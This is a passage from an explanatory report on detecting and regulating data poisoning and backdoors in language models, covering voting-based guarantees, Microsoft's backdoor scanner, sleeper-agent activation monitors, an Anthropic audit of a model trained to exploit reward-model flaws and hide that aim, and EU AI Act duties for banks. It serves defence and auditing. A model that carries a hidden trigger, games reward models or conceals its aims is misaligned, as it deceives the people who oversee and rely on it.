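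Developers could reduce the computation by sharing one pretrained model and dividing only the fine-tuning data, much as Levine and Feizi shared the unlabelled pictures. The guarantee would then cover poison in the fine-tuning data, where contractors are the main risk, but not planted web pages in the pretraining data.

A much more efficient guarantee may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to answer a question, no defence with N examples can withstand many more than N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, voting with the best learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible result. A constant factor could still mean a large improvement in practice.

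### Scanning language models for backdoors

Scanners provide evidence but no guarantee. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for models whose parameters are public. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them as possible triggers. A fragment ranks higher if it changes the model's output and attention (the internal weighting of different parts of the prompt) in ways typical of a trigger.

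Microsoft's security team said these signals flag backdoors reliably and cause few false alarms, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that wrote insecure code. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

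Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 clean models from a public site could produce 200 false alarms. The five missed backdoors are a greater worry for a bank, which can't treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor. An attacker who knows how the scanner works might also design poisoned data that the model doesn't repeat word for word.

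Other methods find clues but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public copy of one of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. The method ranked phrases on the same theme as the trigger highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide what to test next.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, but switching off certain other features did. The experiment shows that a backdoor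 has recognisable parts, but because the researchers already knew the triggers, it doesn't provide a way to find an unknown backdoor.

An owner can also monitor the model while it runs, without first searching for the trigger. "Compositional Threat Analysis" cites experiments in which simple detectors used the internal activity of sleeper-agent models to predict when the models were about to misbehave. The detectors ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and natural or better-hidden ones may look different inside the model.

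### Audits with and without the training data

A 2025 exercise at the AI company Anthropic compared what investigators can find with and without access to training data. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Anthropic calls such an investigation an alignment audit.

The hidden aim concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of human raters during post-training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and wrote documents that presented the flaws as real. After training on these documents, the model learned to exploit 47 of the flaws. It then began to exploit the other five, which suggested it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it expected reward models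 to score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this tendency.

Three teams received the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded, after a total of 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of work respectively. The fourth team, which could only send queries, worked for more than 70 hours but identified fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never found their cause.

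The data seem to have mattered more than the parameters, since the team that needed ten hours used only queries and data. It got the model to mention reward models and an invented Oxford study, and was about to search the training data for those terms when another search led it to the documents. The fastest team examined the model's internal features, but these also led it to the documents.

The fourth team noticed many strange behaviors in the model but couldn't tell whether the developers had trained each one separately. Checking the training data would have ruled this out for many of the behaviors, because it contained no examples of them.

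The comparison is limited because only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic. The documents also stated the flaws openly, which made the data unusually easy to use. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that audits may be harder if a behaviour comes from many slight influences.

The documents were also fairly common, at one in 10,000, or about 450 in a sample of 4.5 million. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data for Souly's largest model were about one in 620,000, so a random sample of the same size would have contained about seven. Gibberish after a trigger also has fewer obvious words to search for than an Oxford study. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can test their methods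 on the same problem.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 covers data, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and security. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, stresses that the Act legally requires resistance to poisoning and checks on the origin of data. The duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

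| Duty | Evidence a bank can offer | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Know the origin of the data and how people collected, labelled and cleaned them (Article 10) | Dataset versions, hashes and logs | Whether the original source was honest |
| Examine the data for possible biases and take measures against them (Article 10) | Records and decisions counted by group | Small groups that nobody thought of checking |
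| Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) | Results on held-back records | Inputs that an attacker chooses |
| Take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning (Article 15) | Access controls, scans, and voting for small models | Whether the model contains a backdoor |

Article 15 requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate", but not proof that a model is free of it. This is sensible because no available test could provide that proof. Article 10 similarly requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". However, "where appropriate" leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. Under a lenient reading, a bank could comply by using an accuracy test and an outlier filter, but a careful attacker can pass both.

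Article 15 also covers pretrained components. A bank that builds on a supplier's language model can't log changes to web pages that the supplier collected years earlier. The bank can scan the model if it has the parameters, but it depends on what the supplier is willing to show about the history of the data.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the kind of model, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but a bank could use its categories to say exactly what it has tested. An auditor can't check a claim that a model has no backdoor, but can check a narrower one, such as that a decision withstands 24 added records from an attacker who can write to the data store without controlling the training.
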